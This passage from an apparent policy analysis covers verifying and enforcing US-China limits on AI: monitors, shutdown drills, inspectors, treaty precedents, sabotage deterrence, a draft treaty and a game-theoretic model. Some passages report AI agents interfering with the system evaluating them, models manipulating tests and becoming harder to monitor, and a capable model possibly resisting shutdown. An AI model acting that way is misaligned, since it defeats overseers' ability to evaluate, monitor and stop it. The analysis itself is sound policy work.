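Testing is the most promising obligation to check without exposing a developer's secrets. The developer could give a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, which fixes them without revealing them. A neutral data centre could then run the tests and release the scores. Network records and re-run samples of the company's computations could later show that it was using the same model. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a company that builds verification tools, gives almost the same example and applies it to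 models that a developer uses only for its own AI research.

Until the neutral data centre exists, foreign observers could watch the tests at the developer's offices. They would see more than the scores, and they would have to trust that the developer was testing the right model. In either case, the rival could confirm which tests the developer ran and their results, but not whether the tests measured the right things or whether the model would behave the same way in real use.

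A rival could partly confirm that a monitor was running. Dong notes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, that well-designed systems can produce tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. A trusted computer could rerun the declared monitor on a random sample of these records and check that the alerts match. Inspectors could also plant violations to test how well the monitor worked.

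The part of the duty that people carry out is harder to confirm, because a log doesn't show whether the person who closed an alert understood it. Inspectors could ask the reviewer to explain a few decisions, but they would then learn about the incidents too. A company might hesitate to discuss its worst near misses with officials from a rival state.

An unannounced drill would probably provide the best evidence that a company can stop a system. Power meters and network taps would show whether activity at the declared sites had fallen. This resembles the INF detector quite closely, because it uses a simple physical measurement and reveals nothing about how the model works. Interrupting service to millions of customers would be expensive, so a company might stop one site at a time, but then the drill wouldn't test whether the company could stop every site at once.

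A successful drill also covers only declared copies and calm conditions. It doesn't show that staff would notice a real emergency, that managers would let them act, or that a capable model couldn't resist.

### Inspectors in place of instruments

Sceptics can fairly object that most of the best tools don't exist yet. If states wait for secure chips, they might not reach an agreement until the 2030s, which could be too late for the AI systems it was meant to cover.

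But governments don't need new instruments if they are willing to send enough people. Coe and Vaynman make this point about Iraq, where inspectors could in principle have watched every suspect site continuously, at a small fraction of the cost of the war. Foreign officials could similarly sit with the engineers in data centres, read the training code, watch the test results and guard the doors.

Keeping one monitoring post staffed around the clock takes about five people, so four posts at each of the 86 data centres in Epoch AI's public list would take about 1,700. Many of them would need skills that AI companies pay highly for. The list covers less than half of the world's AI computing power.

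The loss of secrets would do far more harm. Inspectors who understood what they read would learn which methods worked, and their own governments would want to know. Using a neutral agency wouldn't be enough. Coe and Vaynman recall that the United States reportedly penetrated the UN inspections in Iraq, so a state can't assume that a third party will keep its secrets. The side that is ahead would also lose more. If American laboratories are several months ahead, a Chinese inspector could learn more from them than an American inspector could learn from Chinese laboratories, particularly as Chinese developers already publish many of their models.

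Governments could reduce this loss by accepting simpler rules. Inspectors need to know a lot about a data centre to confirm that it is doing only permitted work, but very little to confirm that it is switched off. Coe and Vaynman note a similar option between the wars, when the powers could have made limits on armoured forces easy to verify by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but nobody wanted to give up cars and lorries. An AI shutdown would protect developers' secrets, but it would likewise deprive everyone of the services that the data centres provide.

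Intrusive inspection is therefore a substitute, but mainly for governments that fear AI more than they fear each other. Governments don't seem to have reached that point yet. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes Vice President JD Vance as saying he didn't know whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, because China might not pause too. Inspectors could check whether China had paused, if Washington would accept Chinese inspectors in return.

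If the fear does come suddenly, for instance after a serious accident, governments will have to use whatever is ready. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) argues that, with the right preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of checking large AI projects would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. The preparations include secure ways to check hardware and a partial inspection system, set up early, that governments could expand quickly. IFP, an American think tank, wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

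The two countries could develop the tools together without giving much away. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, find that verification is one of the more suitable subjects for joint research, and point out that American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify nuclear agreements during the Cold War. A sensible first project would be to install network taps and power meters on a small cluster running an open-weight model, and have engineers from both countries try to distinguish training from inference. Neither side would have to reveal a secret, because anyone can already download the model.

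## Responding when a state breaks its commitment

If network taps showed that a data centre in Guizhou or Texas had trained a model above an agreed limit, the other government would still have to establish who was responsible, decide whether the breach was serious, choose a response and carry it out. The accused state can obstruct each of these steps, and the United States and China can do so better than almost any other state.

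### Between detection and response

Detecting a training run doesn't establish which government, if any, is behind it. The chips might belong to a cloud company, and the customer might be a shell company in a third country. Beijing or Washington might have ordered the run or known nothing about it, and the right response would differ greatly between the two cases. If the accuser has to keep its evidence secret to protect a spy, the accused government can simply deny the run. It can also blame a company and promise an investigation that takes months.

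Two states can agree on the facts and still disagree about how serious a breach is. A training run 2% over the limit could be a metering error, but one at ten times the limit could not. Treaties between two powers usually leave such judgments to a joint commission that decides by consensus, so the accused state can block a finding by disagreeing or not attending. When the United States formally accused Russia of violating New START in January 2023, Russia had not attended a session of the treaty's commission since October 2021, as Wasil and colleagues recount.

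The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto either. A permanent member can veto even measures against itself, because the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from votes on peaceful settlement. The Council is therefore useless for punishing a breach by the United States or China, the two leading AI powers. It could act against a smaller country if no permanent member wanted to protect that country.

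Even after the Security Council approves sanctions, each UN member has to apply them at home, and a member that profits from trade with the offender may not try very hard. In March 2024 Russia, which was getting ammunition from North Korea, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that tracked violations of the UN sanctions on North Korea. The sanctions stayed in force, but the panel's reports stopped.

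### Four precedents

The table compares three weapons treaties with the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and enforces them without a treaty.

| Arrangement | Duty | Inspection power | Known breach | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, with the IAEA | States without nuclear weapons must not acquire them | Regular visits to declared sites, and special inspections elsewhere on request | North Korea hid plutonium production | North Korea left the treaty, tested a bomb and then faced UN sanctions |
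| Chemical Weapons Convention | No making, keeping or using chemical weapons | Routine and short-notice inspections | Syria used them after joining | Western missile strikes, and the loss of Syria's voting rights |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No making or keeping biological weapons | None | The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme | No penalty |
| FATF | Laws and policing against illicit finance | Peer review about every six years | Pakistan did too little against terrorist financing | Four years on a public list, and reforms |

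The IAEA detected North Korea's breach early. In 1992 its inspectors found that the country's account of its plutonium did not match their samples, and in February 1993, using intelligence from member states, the agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused and threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994, but the deal collapsed in 2002 and North Korea withdrew from the treaty the next year. The Security Council first imposed sanctions in October 2006, more than 13 years after the refusal and five days after the country's first nuclear test. North Korea now has an estimated 50 warheads.

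Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 because the United States was threatening to bomb it over a sarin attack near Damascus. The threat succeeded in getting Syria to hand over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but Syria kept some weapons and went on using them. In October 2017, a joint team from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections, blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack that April. The following month, Syria's ally Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate.

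The OPCW's members avoided the veto by taking decisions by majority vote. In 2018 they empowered the organisation to identify attackers, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Majority voting solved the problem of attribution, but losing voting rights was a trivial penalty for a government fighting for its survival. The United States imposed a heavier punishment without the Security Council's approval, launching missile strikes alone in 2017 and with Britain and France in 2018.

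The Soviet case was simpler because nobody could inspect Soviet facilities. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised the matter the next year, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Other members of the Biological Weapons Convention could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, but none filed a complaint. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the biological weapons programme in 1992, after the Soviet state had collapsed.

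FATF relies on banks to enforce its standards. Experts from other countries review each member's laws and how well it applies them, and FATF puts countries with serious gaps on a public "grey list", or on a blacklist in the worst cases. Large banks then change how they treat business with those countries and become unofficial enforcers, according to *FACT Sheets* from the FACT Coalition, an American group that campaigns for financial transparency. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper estimated that grey-listing cuts the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022, and during that time its courts convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of a militant group, of financing terrorism.

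In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026), a former chair of FATF's risk group, argues that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control. Wagman points out that governments built nuclear weapons at identifiable sites, while private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure spread around the world. Under the proposal, independent expert panels would judge companies and states by results. Those that complied would gain market access and cooperation, and the rest would face rising costs. This would not have to wait decades for governments to ratify a treaty.

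### Where the comparison with AI fails

The Soviet Union is the closest precedent for a breach by the United States or China. Unlike North Korea, Syria and Pakistan, it was not much weaker than the countries that wanted to punish it, and it escaped punishment. An agreement with inspectors would only partly fix the problem of powerful states escaping punishment.

FATF has the same weakness. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine but did not agree to Ukraine's repeated requests to blacklist Russia, because its members decide by consensus. Listing works partly because a bank that loses its partners in New York can no longer move dollars, but a laboratory that already has its chips can train a model without anyone's cooperation. A bank also gives up little by avoiding a listed country, while a company that refuses to use a banned but superior AI model may lose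 business to one that uses it. Wagman's approach could probably work against a mid-sized country that wanted to host careless developers, but Wagman accepts that it would also need an understanding between Washington and Beijing.

Members of the weapons treaties could also take years over a case because a few more kilograms of plutonium or sarin did not decide the balance of power, whereas states might have to respond to an AI breakout within months. They also had physical evidence to work with. Investigators could match the sarin used in 2017 to Syria's own stockpile by its chemistry, and inspectors can watch a state destroy a tank of nerve agent. But a state could delete a forbidden model in front of inspectors and still keep a copy on a few hard drives.

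### What a government could do about a breach

Publishing the evidence is the easiest response, and the threat to do it is credible because a government needs nobody's permission. The main drawback is that its intelligence agencies may lose a source, since the rival will try to close off whatever revealed the violation. The risk of escalation is low, although a government that has publicly denied a violation finds it harder to stop quietly. Exposure may hurt a company that needs foreign customers, but a government can withstand it for years, as Moscow did for 12 years when accused over the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. Many governments would also want more than Washington's word after its false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003, so readings from jointly sealed instruments would be more convincing than a leaked intelligence report.

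Cutting off a state's access to markets or chips hurts more, and the threat is credible because the United States has already imposed such restrictions. But the existing chip controls apply regardless of how China behaves. The United States would have to relax them under the agreement before it could threaten to reimpose them as a penalty, and few American politicians want to relax them.

Trade penalties cost both sides money. When Washington restricted sales of one Nvidia chip to China in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge, and three months later the government agreed to let sales resume. That September, Washington extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. Ten days later Beijing announced broad controls on rare earths, the metals manufacturers need for magnets, chips and weapons, and Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Within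 weeks both governments had suspended their new measures, and China had shown that it could make the United States back down without using force.

A state can also respond by suspending its own restraint. Wasil and colleagues describe a limited version in the New START dispute, where the United States answered Russia's suspension by revoking Russian inspectors' visas but kept to the limits on weapons. In AI, this threat is credible because companies would want to restart. But restarting brings back the danger the state signed the agreement to avoid, so whether it is worthwhile depends on what the state gains. The military risk is small at first, and the bigger risk is that the agreement collapses. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty, and left the treaty in 2019. Both countries are now free to build such missiles. A graduated response, such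 as raising one limit for 90 days, would leave more room to repair the agreement.

Governments could agree in advance on ways to disable each other's chips remotely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) mentions two designs. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's data centres that would let either country permanently shut down the other's chips. Alternatively, manufacturers could build locks into new chips that would stop them working unless several countries kept renewing their approval.

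Using either would take little effort, but the threat is credible only if the hardware is secure, and no existing chip has a lock that a determined state couldn't remove. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop secure mechanisms, and think that fitting them to existing chips might take another one or two. The punishing state would also have to accept the same switch in its own data centres. Both the Pentagon and China, which has already questioned Nvidia about suspected back doors, would find that hard.

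The danger of escalation could also be severe. A country that loses all its AI chips in one afternoon may lose hospital systems and air defences along with the forbidden project, and could reasonably think a war had started. In a crisis over Taiwan, each side would be tempted to disable the other's chips first. A licence that lapses over several weeks seems much safer than a permanent kill switch, because it leaves time to talk.

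The last resort is to damage the project itself. The United States and Israel reportedly built Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and both countries bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In response, Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar and stopped cooperating with the IAEA, which could then no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but China and the United States could, so a threat by either to bomb the other's data centres is much harder to believe.

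### Whether the threat of sabotage already deters

Some strategists believe it anyway. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, argued that the great powers were already approaching a standoff based on sabotage. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

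1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate all the others. If it lost control of the system, everyone could die.
2. Its rivals can't accept either outcome, so they will watch for such a project and act before it succeeds.
3. They have the means. They could secretly spoil a training run, attack the data centre's computers openly or, if that failed, bomb the chips or the power supply.
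4. Each state knows this, so none makes an open bid for dominance.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the standoff has to be actively maintained. They want governments to tell each other which steps would follow which provocations, build data centres far from cities and open them to some inspection. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* reviews the debate that followed. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford writes that one source of confusion is whether the three authors are predicting this standoff or recommending it.

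The threat of sabotage deters a state only if its rival can see what it is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres, the easiest things to watch, are poor measures of progress. In January 2025 DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that owed much to better algorithms. The next advance could also come too fast for spies to report in time, or from one of many scattered laboratories.

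Both false alarms and missed violations would be dangerous. If China stockpiled chips for an ordinary national cloud service, American analysts might mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence, and the United States might sabotage it needlessly. Analysts might also miss a real attempt. A government that fears missing one has a reason to strike on weak evidence, and its rival, knowing this, has a reason to strike first. Spying could also provoke a crisis, because an agent who can tell how far a laboratory has got is well placed to steal its methods.

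The objection about red lines seems even stronger. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects that such a project would take months and that rivals could notice and disrupt it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, replies that this leaves very little margin for error. A laboratory can also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. If AI led 26% of a company's research last summer and leads 35% this winter, it is hard to say when a rival should have attacked. Moving the line back to dangerous capabilities doesn't help much, because a model built to write better software will usually be better at AI research too, and developers can't predict by how much.

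Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI points out that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Sabotage might also achieve too little. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can restore the last good one. According to MIRI, even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them. This is a small sample, and war games are weak evidence, but the threat of a delay doesn't seem enough to deter a government that believes it is competing for control of the world. A rival would have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

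Attacking a state's AI infrastructure in response to a breach risks war. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* notes that states' red lines on AI are unclear, and asks how escalatory such an attack would be and whether AI companies and scientists would be lawful targets in a war. Nobody has settled these questions, so an attacker would have to guess how the other state would respond. Better defences could increase the risk. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage secretly, deterrence would depend only on the threat of missiles.

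Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, object that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, replies that such threats are self-defence rather than aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one. It predicts that norms will change once governments understand the stakes, much as governments came to accept nuclear deterrence.

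States may deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, but there is little sign of it yet. AI already does a large share of the leading laboratories' research, and neither the United States nor China has publicly threatened to attack the other's data centres over it. Secret sabotage could be happening without outsiders knowing, but an unstated threat with no defined trigger is a poor way to enforce a rule. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang seem right that a state would consider sabotage if it believed a rival was about to dominate it, which is a reason to agree on something safer beforehand.

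### The draft treaty of November 2025

MIRI's answer was to move the red line much earlier, to the production and concentration of chips. Seven months later, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty that does this. It would stop all progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing AI.

The United States and China would form an Executive Council that would run the agreement by consensus and could later admit other members. A technical body under the Council would track chips, check how their owners used them and define forbidden research. Its director could tighten the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

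The main rules would be strict:

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, which is less than developers have already used for dozens of models. Further training of an existing model could use at most 10²³.
- Any run above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site.
- Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into declared, monitored sites, and it would then update its chip register at least every 90 days.
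- If the technical body couldn't verify what a site's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

The draft requires an operator to shut down whenever inspectors can't rule out a breach, whereas most treaties require the accuser to prove one. The operator therefore gains nothing by obstructing the inspectors. The draft also treats any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the parties don't have to argue about intentions.

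A party that suspected a breach would notify the other side, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the Council then ordered a challenge inspection, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. The process could take six days. A secret site with 10,000 H100s could pass the 10²⁴ limit in three days, so the inspectors might well arrive after it had done so. But the same chips would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶. Setting the limit far below the dangerous level therefore gives the parties time to respond, as long as algorithms don't improve too fast. That is why the draft also restricts research.

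If the Council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions" such as hacking, seizing chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, a state would have to try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council before taking protective action. It would then have to say publicly what it was attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It couldn't use the action to take territory or change a government. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action afterwards.

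This process could work against a third country, but it has a serious flaw when the accused is one of the two main members. A challenge inspection and a finding of violation both require consensus in the Council, which starts with two members, so the accused could block either step. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule for challenge inspections, which go ahead unless three quarters of its executive council vote to stop them.

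Scher and colleagues partly address this gap by letting any party take protective action on credible evidence, without waiting for the Council. For a breach by China or the United States, the treaty therefore still depends on the threat of sabotage. It would at least set earlier and clearer red lines, and keep the chips in known places where they are easier to watch and, if necessary, destroy. But it is hard to imagine an American president accepting a Chinese strike on a data centre in Texas because a treaty forbade retaliation. The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would not count a training run as one.

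Under the draft agreement, a state that wanted to withdraw would have to give 12 months' notice and, before it left, hand over or destroy its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues admit that this is difficult in practice, and that sanctions didn't stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If China or the United States were determined to race, it would presumably keep its chips. The two designs for disabling chips remotely are meant for that situation, but the draft doesn't require them for withdrawal.

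Scher and colleagues also say that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and propose reaching one in stages, starting with transparency.

### Warning signs and brakes without trust

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, asks for much less. The essay appeared in September, days after Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier" inside companies, between companies and governments, and eventually with China. Wagman thinks the agreement with China would be by far the hardest of the three, and that the other two may depend on it.

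Wagman doesn't expect the two countries to agree on privacy, censorship or military AI, and would leave those out. Neither gains from losing control of a system that can copy itself, speed up the creation of its successors, evade oversight or help cause a biological or cyber catastrophe. They could therefore agree in advance on signs that developers were getting close to such a system:

- AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research on its own
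- models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests
- sharp gains in dangerous biological or cyber skills
- unusual jumps in the use of computing power
- ways of developing AI that leave people much less able to see what it is doing

If the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would slow or pause specified steps before they reached it. Wagman considers this more realistic than a permanent speed limit, and it should be easier to sign because signatories give up nothing on the first day.

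The warning signs that would require governments to slow AI development under such a pact are already appearing. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with the system that was evaluating them. AISI has found that new models are getting harder to monitor, and AI's share of research at the leading laboratories has grown quickly. Governments that signed the pact this winter would have to slow down almost immediately or set the thresholds above today's levels, and they would probably choose the higher thresholds.

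A rival state might notice a jump in computing power from outside, but the other signs appear first in a developer's own records. A company that wanted to avoid a pause could test less, or count a project as human-led because a person had signed it off. A model that got better at manipulating its tests might even seem to manipulate them less often. Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, which would help, but Wagman points out that neither Beijing nor Washington would learn from this whether the other country's laboratories had carried on in secret.

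Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. The aim is to make cheating easy enough to detect, and the penalty severe enough, that a state that trusts nobody would rationally comply. Banks and markets can impose that penalty on a country the size of Pakistan. For the United States or China, the most believable penalty is that the other side stops limiting its own AI development, which deters only a government that would rather keep the agreement than race.

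## Whether rival states gain by complying

Many people in Washington doubt that the United States would rather keep an AI agreement than race, or that it should.

### The race objection

A government that slows its own developers cannot slow its rival's. The rival keeps training, takes the lead and gains whatever military and economic advantages the lead brings. The government that held back may not even be safer, because a catastrophe caused by the rival's AI could reach it too. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) made this objection to Amodei's call for pacing and sided with Trump, who had been posting about the need to win.

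In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Anthropic chief executive Amodei said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still takes this worry seriously but thinks American companies can slow down together without giving up the country's lead. He argues that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent the time on safety.

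Whether the United States has a year to spare depends on how far ahead of China it is. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, puts the lead at four to eight months. But it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from training on the outputs of American models. If China got close, the United States could speed up again. The group adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so racing might just give China the same capabilities sooner.

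These estimates are one group's judgments, and Gan's November 2026 model of AI restraint uses them as inputs. The model follows a leader and a follower from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. In the model, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and keeps doing safety research, and 27% if both pause for 12 months. The rival's cooperation therefore reduces the risk very little during a short pause. It matters for a longer one, because the follower would overtake a leader that paused alone for more than 12 months, while a joint pause of 24 months would cut the risk to 7%.

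The 7% figure depends on the generous assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both countries' AI, for instance by using its own for defence. If the second country's AI stays dangerous until that country also finishes, a 24-month joint pause leaves the risk at 79%.

Some ways of slowing down unilaterally may be worse than racing. In Gan's model, a cap on the leader's monthly risk raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97% if the follower keeps racing. Making the leader do its research with older models raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end of the race, when its AI is most capable, so a follower with weaker safety practices can catch up when that is most dangerous. A steadier rule, under which the leader may spend 5% of its compute on capability research and must spend 25% on safety, lowers the risk to 41%.

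This poses a problem for the AI Futures Project, which proposes versions of all three rules. The group prefers the risk cap, if regulators can run it well, because it slows developers late. It argues that time is most valuable then, since more capable AI can help with safety research. Which side is right depends mainly on whether the follower keeps racing. The race objection therefore seems much stronger against rules that take effect late than against a short early pause.

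### The dilemma in numbers

Gan models the choice between restraint and racing as a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Each country either pauses its capability research or advances it. Gan assumes that a country values its survival at 1 and control over advanced AI at another 4, which the two share equally unless one advances alone. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys all this value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

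| What happens | Calculation | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the rival doesn't answer | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

If the rival pauses, a country gets a payoff of 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If the rival advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Advancing is better either way, so both countries advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

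On these numbers, the race objection holds for a country acting alone. But it doesn't show that the country should refuse an agreement, because both countries gain 1.5 if they can enforce mutual restraint.

### What monitoring changes

Monitoring can make restraint stick by giving the other country a chance to respond. Let m be the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make while a breakout was under way, and w the response window in months. If findings come at random but at a steady rate, the chance that inspectors find nothing during the window is e^(−mw), where e is about 2.718, the base of natural logarithms. Gan's condition for deterrence then follows in four steps:

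1. A country that breaks out gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time. If inspectors do, the rival restarts its own programme, both race, and the cheater gets 1.0.
2. On average, then, cheating pays 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw).
3. Complying pays 2.5, so a country complies as long as 2.2 × e^(−mw) is no more than 1.5.
4. Taking natural logarithms (ln), this means that mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Gan calls this number ξ, the Greek letter xi, and it measures how tempting a breakout is. The condition is therefore m ≥ ξ/w.

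The cost of monitoring doesn't appear in this condition because both countries pay it in advance, whether or not they later cheat. The rival's threat to restart is believable because racing yields it 1.0, while waiting yields 0.6.

Countries will accept only a limited amount of monitoring because it reduces their payoff from the agreement. In Gan's example, monitoring at a rate of m findings a month reduces each country's payoff from 2.5 to 2.5 − 27m. A country joins only if this is at least the 1.0 it would get from racing, so m can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 findings a month. An agreement is possible when the monitoring needed to deter cheating is below this limit.

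The response window is 12 months at the start of the pause, so deterrence requires a detection rate of 0.383/12, or 0.0319 a month, which is well below the limit. This is surprisingly little monitoring, since inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a breakout and have only a 32% chance of finding it within the window.

A government that broke out anyway would therefore succeed 68% of the time. The agreement still holds because a 32% chance of losing mutual restraint outweighs the gain from a breakout. Few defence ministries would be happy with those odds. To make a breakout fail nine times out of ten, the two countries would need about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either would pay for. Even if they spent the most they were willing to, a breakout at the start would succeed about half the time. Monitoring that is adequate on paper leaves a government badly exposed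 if it has misjudged how much its rival wants to win.

### Why the window shrinks

The follower in Gan's example starts six months behind. At first, 81% of its progress comes from the leader's ideas and the rest from its own research. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to copy, so it has to close the remaining gap mostly through its own research.

That work gets faster as compute grows. In the model, compute doubles every six months and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so the follower's research capacity doubles every year. A follower that breaks out in month 12 has to cover the same distance as one that breaks out on the first day, but has twice the research capacity.

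| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The countries stop gaining from the agreement when the last column falls below 1.0, the payoff from racing. This happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has reached 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but the inspections required would leave both countries worse off than racing. The leader is as far ahead in month 19 as it was on the first day, so a government that watched only the gap between the best American and Chinese models would miss the problem.

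Gan proposes the calculation as a test for real plans. One of them, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, has the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. A five-year pause would need much better terms than those in the example, and some changes help a lot:

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries gain |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
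| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never, even at the start |
| A government takes one month to respond | 14.8 |
| A government takes two months to respond | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

The half-price agreement lasts almost as long as it needs to. It has to hold until month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause, because after that a cheater wouldn't have time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

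Each month a government spends arguing about how to respond shortens the agreement by about four months. That is a large loss, given that 13 years passed between when North Korea refused an inspection and the first UN sanctions.

Matched safety research makes mutual restraint less dangerous. Gan's simulations suggest that it would cut the risk during a 36-month joint pause by about a third. In the game, this lowers the chance of catastrophe under restraint from 10% to 6.8% and raises the payoff to 2.6. Each country then has more to lose by cheating and will pay more for monitoring.

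But somebody would have to check that the research really was about safety. The AI Futures Project thinks regulators would find that very hard, since much research improves both safety and capability. It proposes making companies publish the work, so that a company using its safety budget to build a stronger model would be helping its competitors. Rival states could agree to the same rule, but each would have to accept that the other would learn anything useful from the results.

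### Near-equal rivals

Gan finds that arms control is harder between equals, even though neither has to accept second place. A leader's advantage gives it warning time if its rival cheats, and a closer rival can erase that advantage sooner.

If the follower were still six months behind but had as much compute as the leader and relied on its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for, so the agreement couldn't start. It could start if monitoring cost half as much, because a window of 3.45 months would then be enough.

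If the two countries are also equally capable, a breakout puts the cheater ahead immediately, before any monitoring can catch it. An agreement then makes sense only if a small lead is harmless. If a cheater needed a lead worth 12 months of full-speed progress before it could do anything decisive, both countries would gain from the agreement until month 12.4. If six months' worth were enough, they would never sign.

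China may well be closer to the United States than Gan's follower is to the leader. The follower does its own research at the speed that 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, while Epoch AI's estimates suggest that China has roughly a seventh as much AI computing power as the five largest American owners. In Gan's cases equivalent to about 7% and 18% of the leader's compute, the agreement lasts 8 months and 2.5 months. The comparison with China is rough because it treats each country as a single laboratory and assumes that only compute determines the speed of research. Still, 18.9 months is more likely to be too long than too short for the United States and China.

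### How far to trust the numbers

Gan didn't estimate the four payoffs from evidence and says that no evidence exists for the most important ones, the values of survival and control. The result is very sensitive to them. If a government valued control at 6 instead of 4, with all else equal, Gan's formulas would end support for the agreement at about month 12. At 3, support would last until about month 30. At 2, the dilemma would disappear, because a breakout would be worth no more than mutual restraint, and a country whose rival advanced would do better to wait than to race.

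The dates are therefore less reliable than the direction of each effect, such as the need for more monitoring when rivals care a lot about winning.

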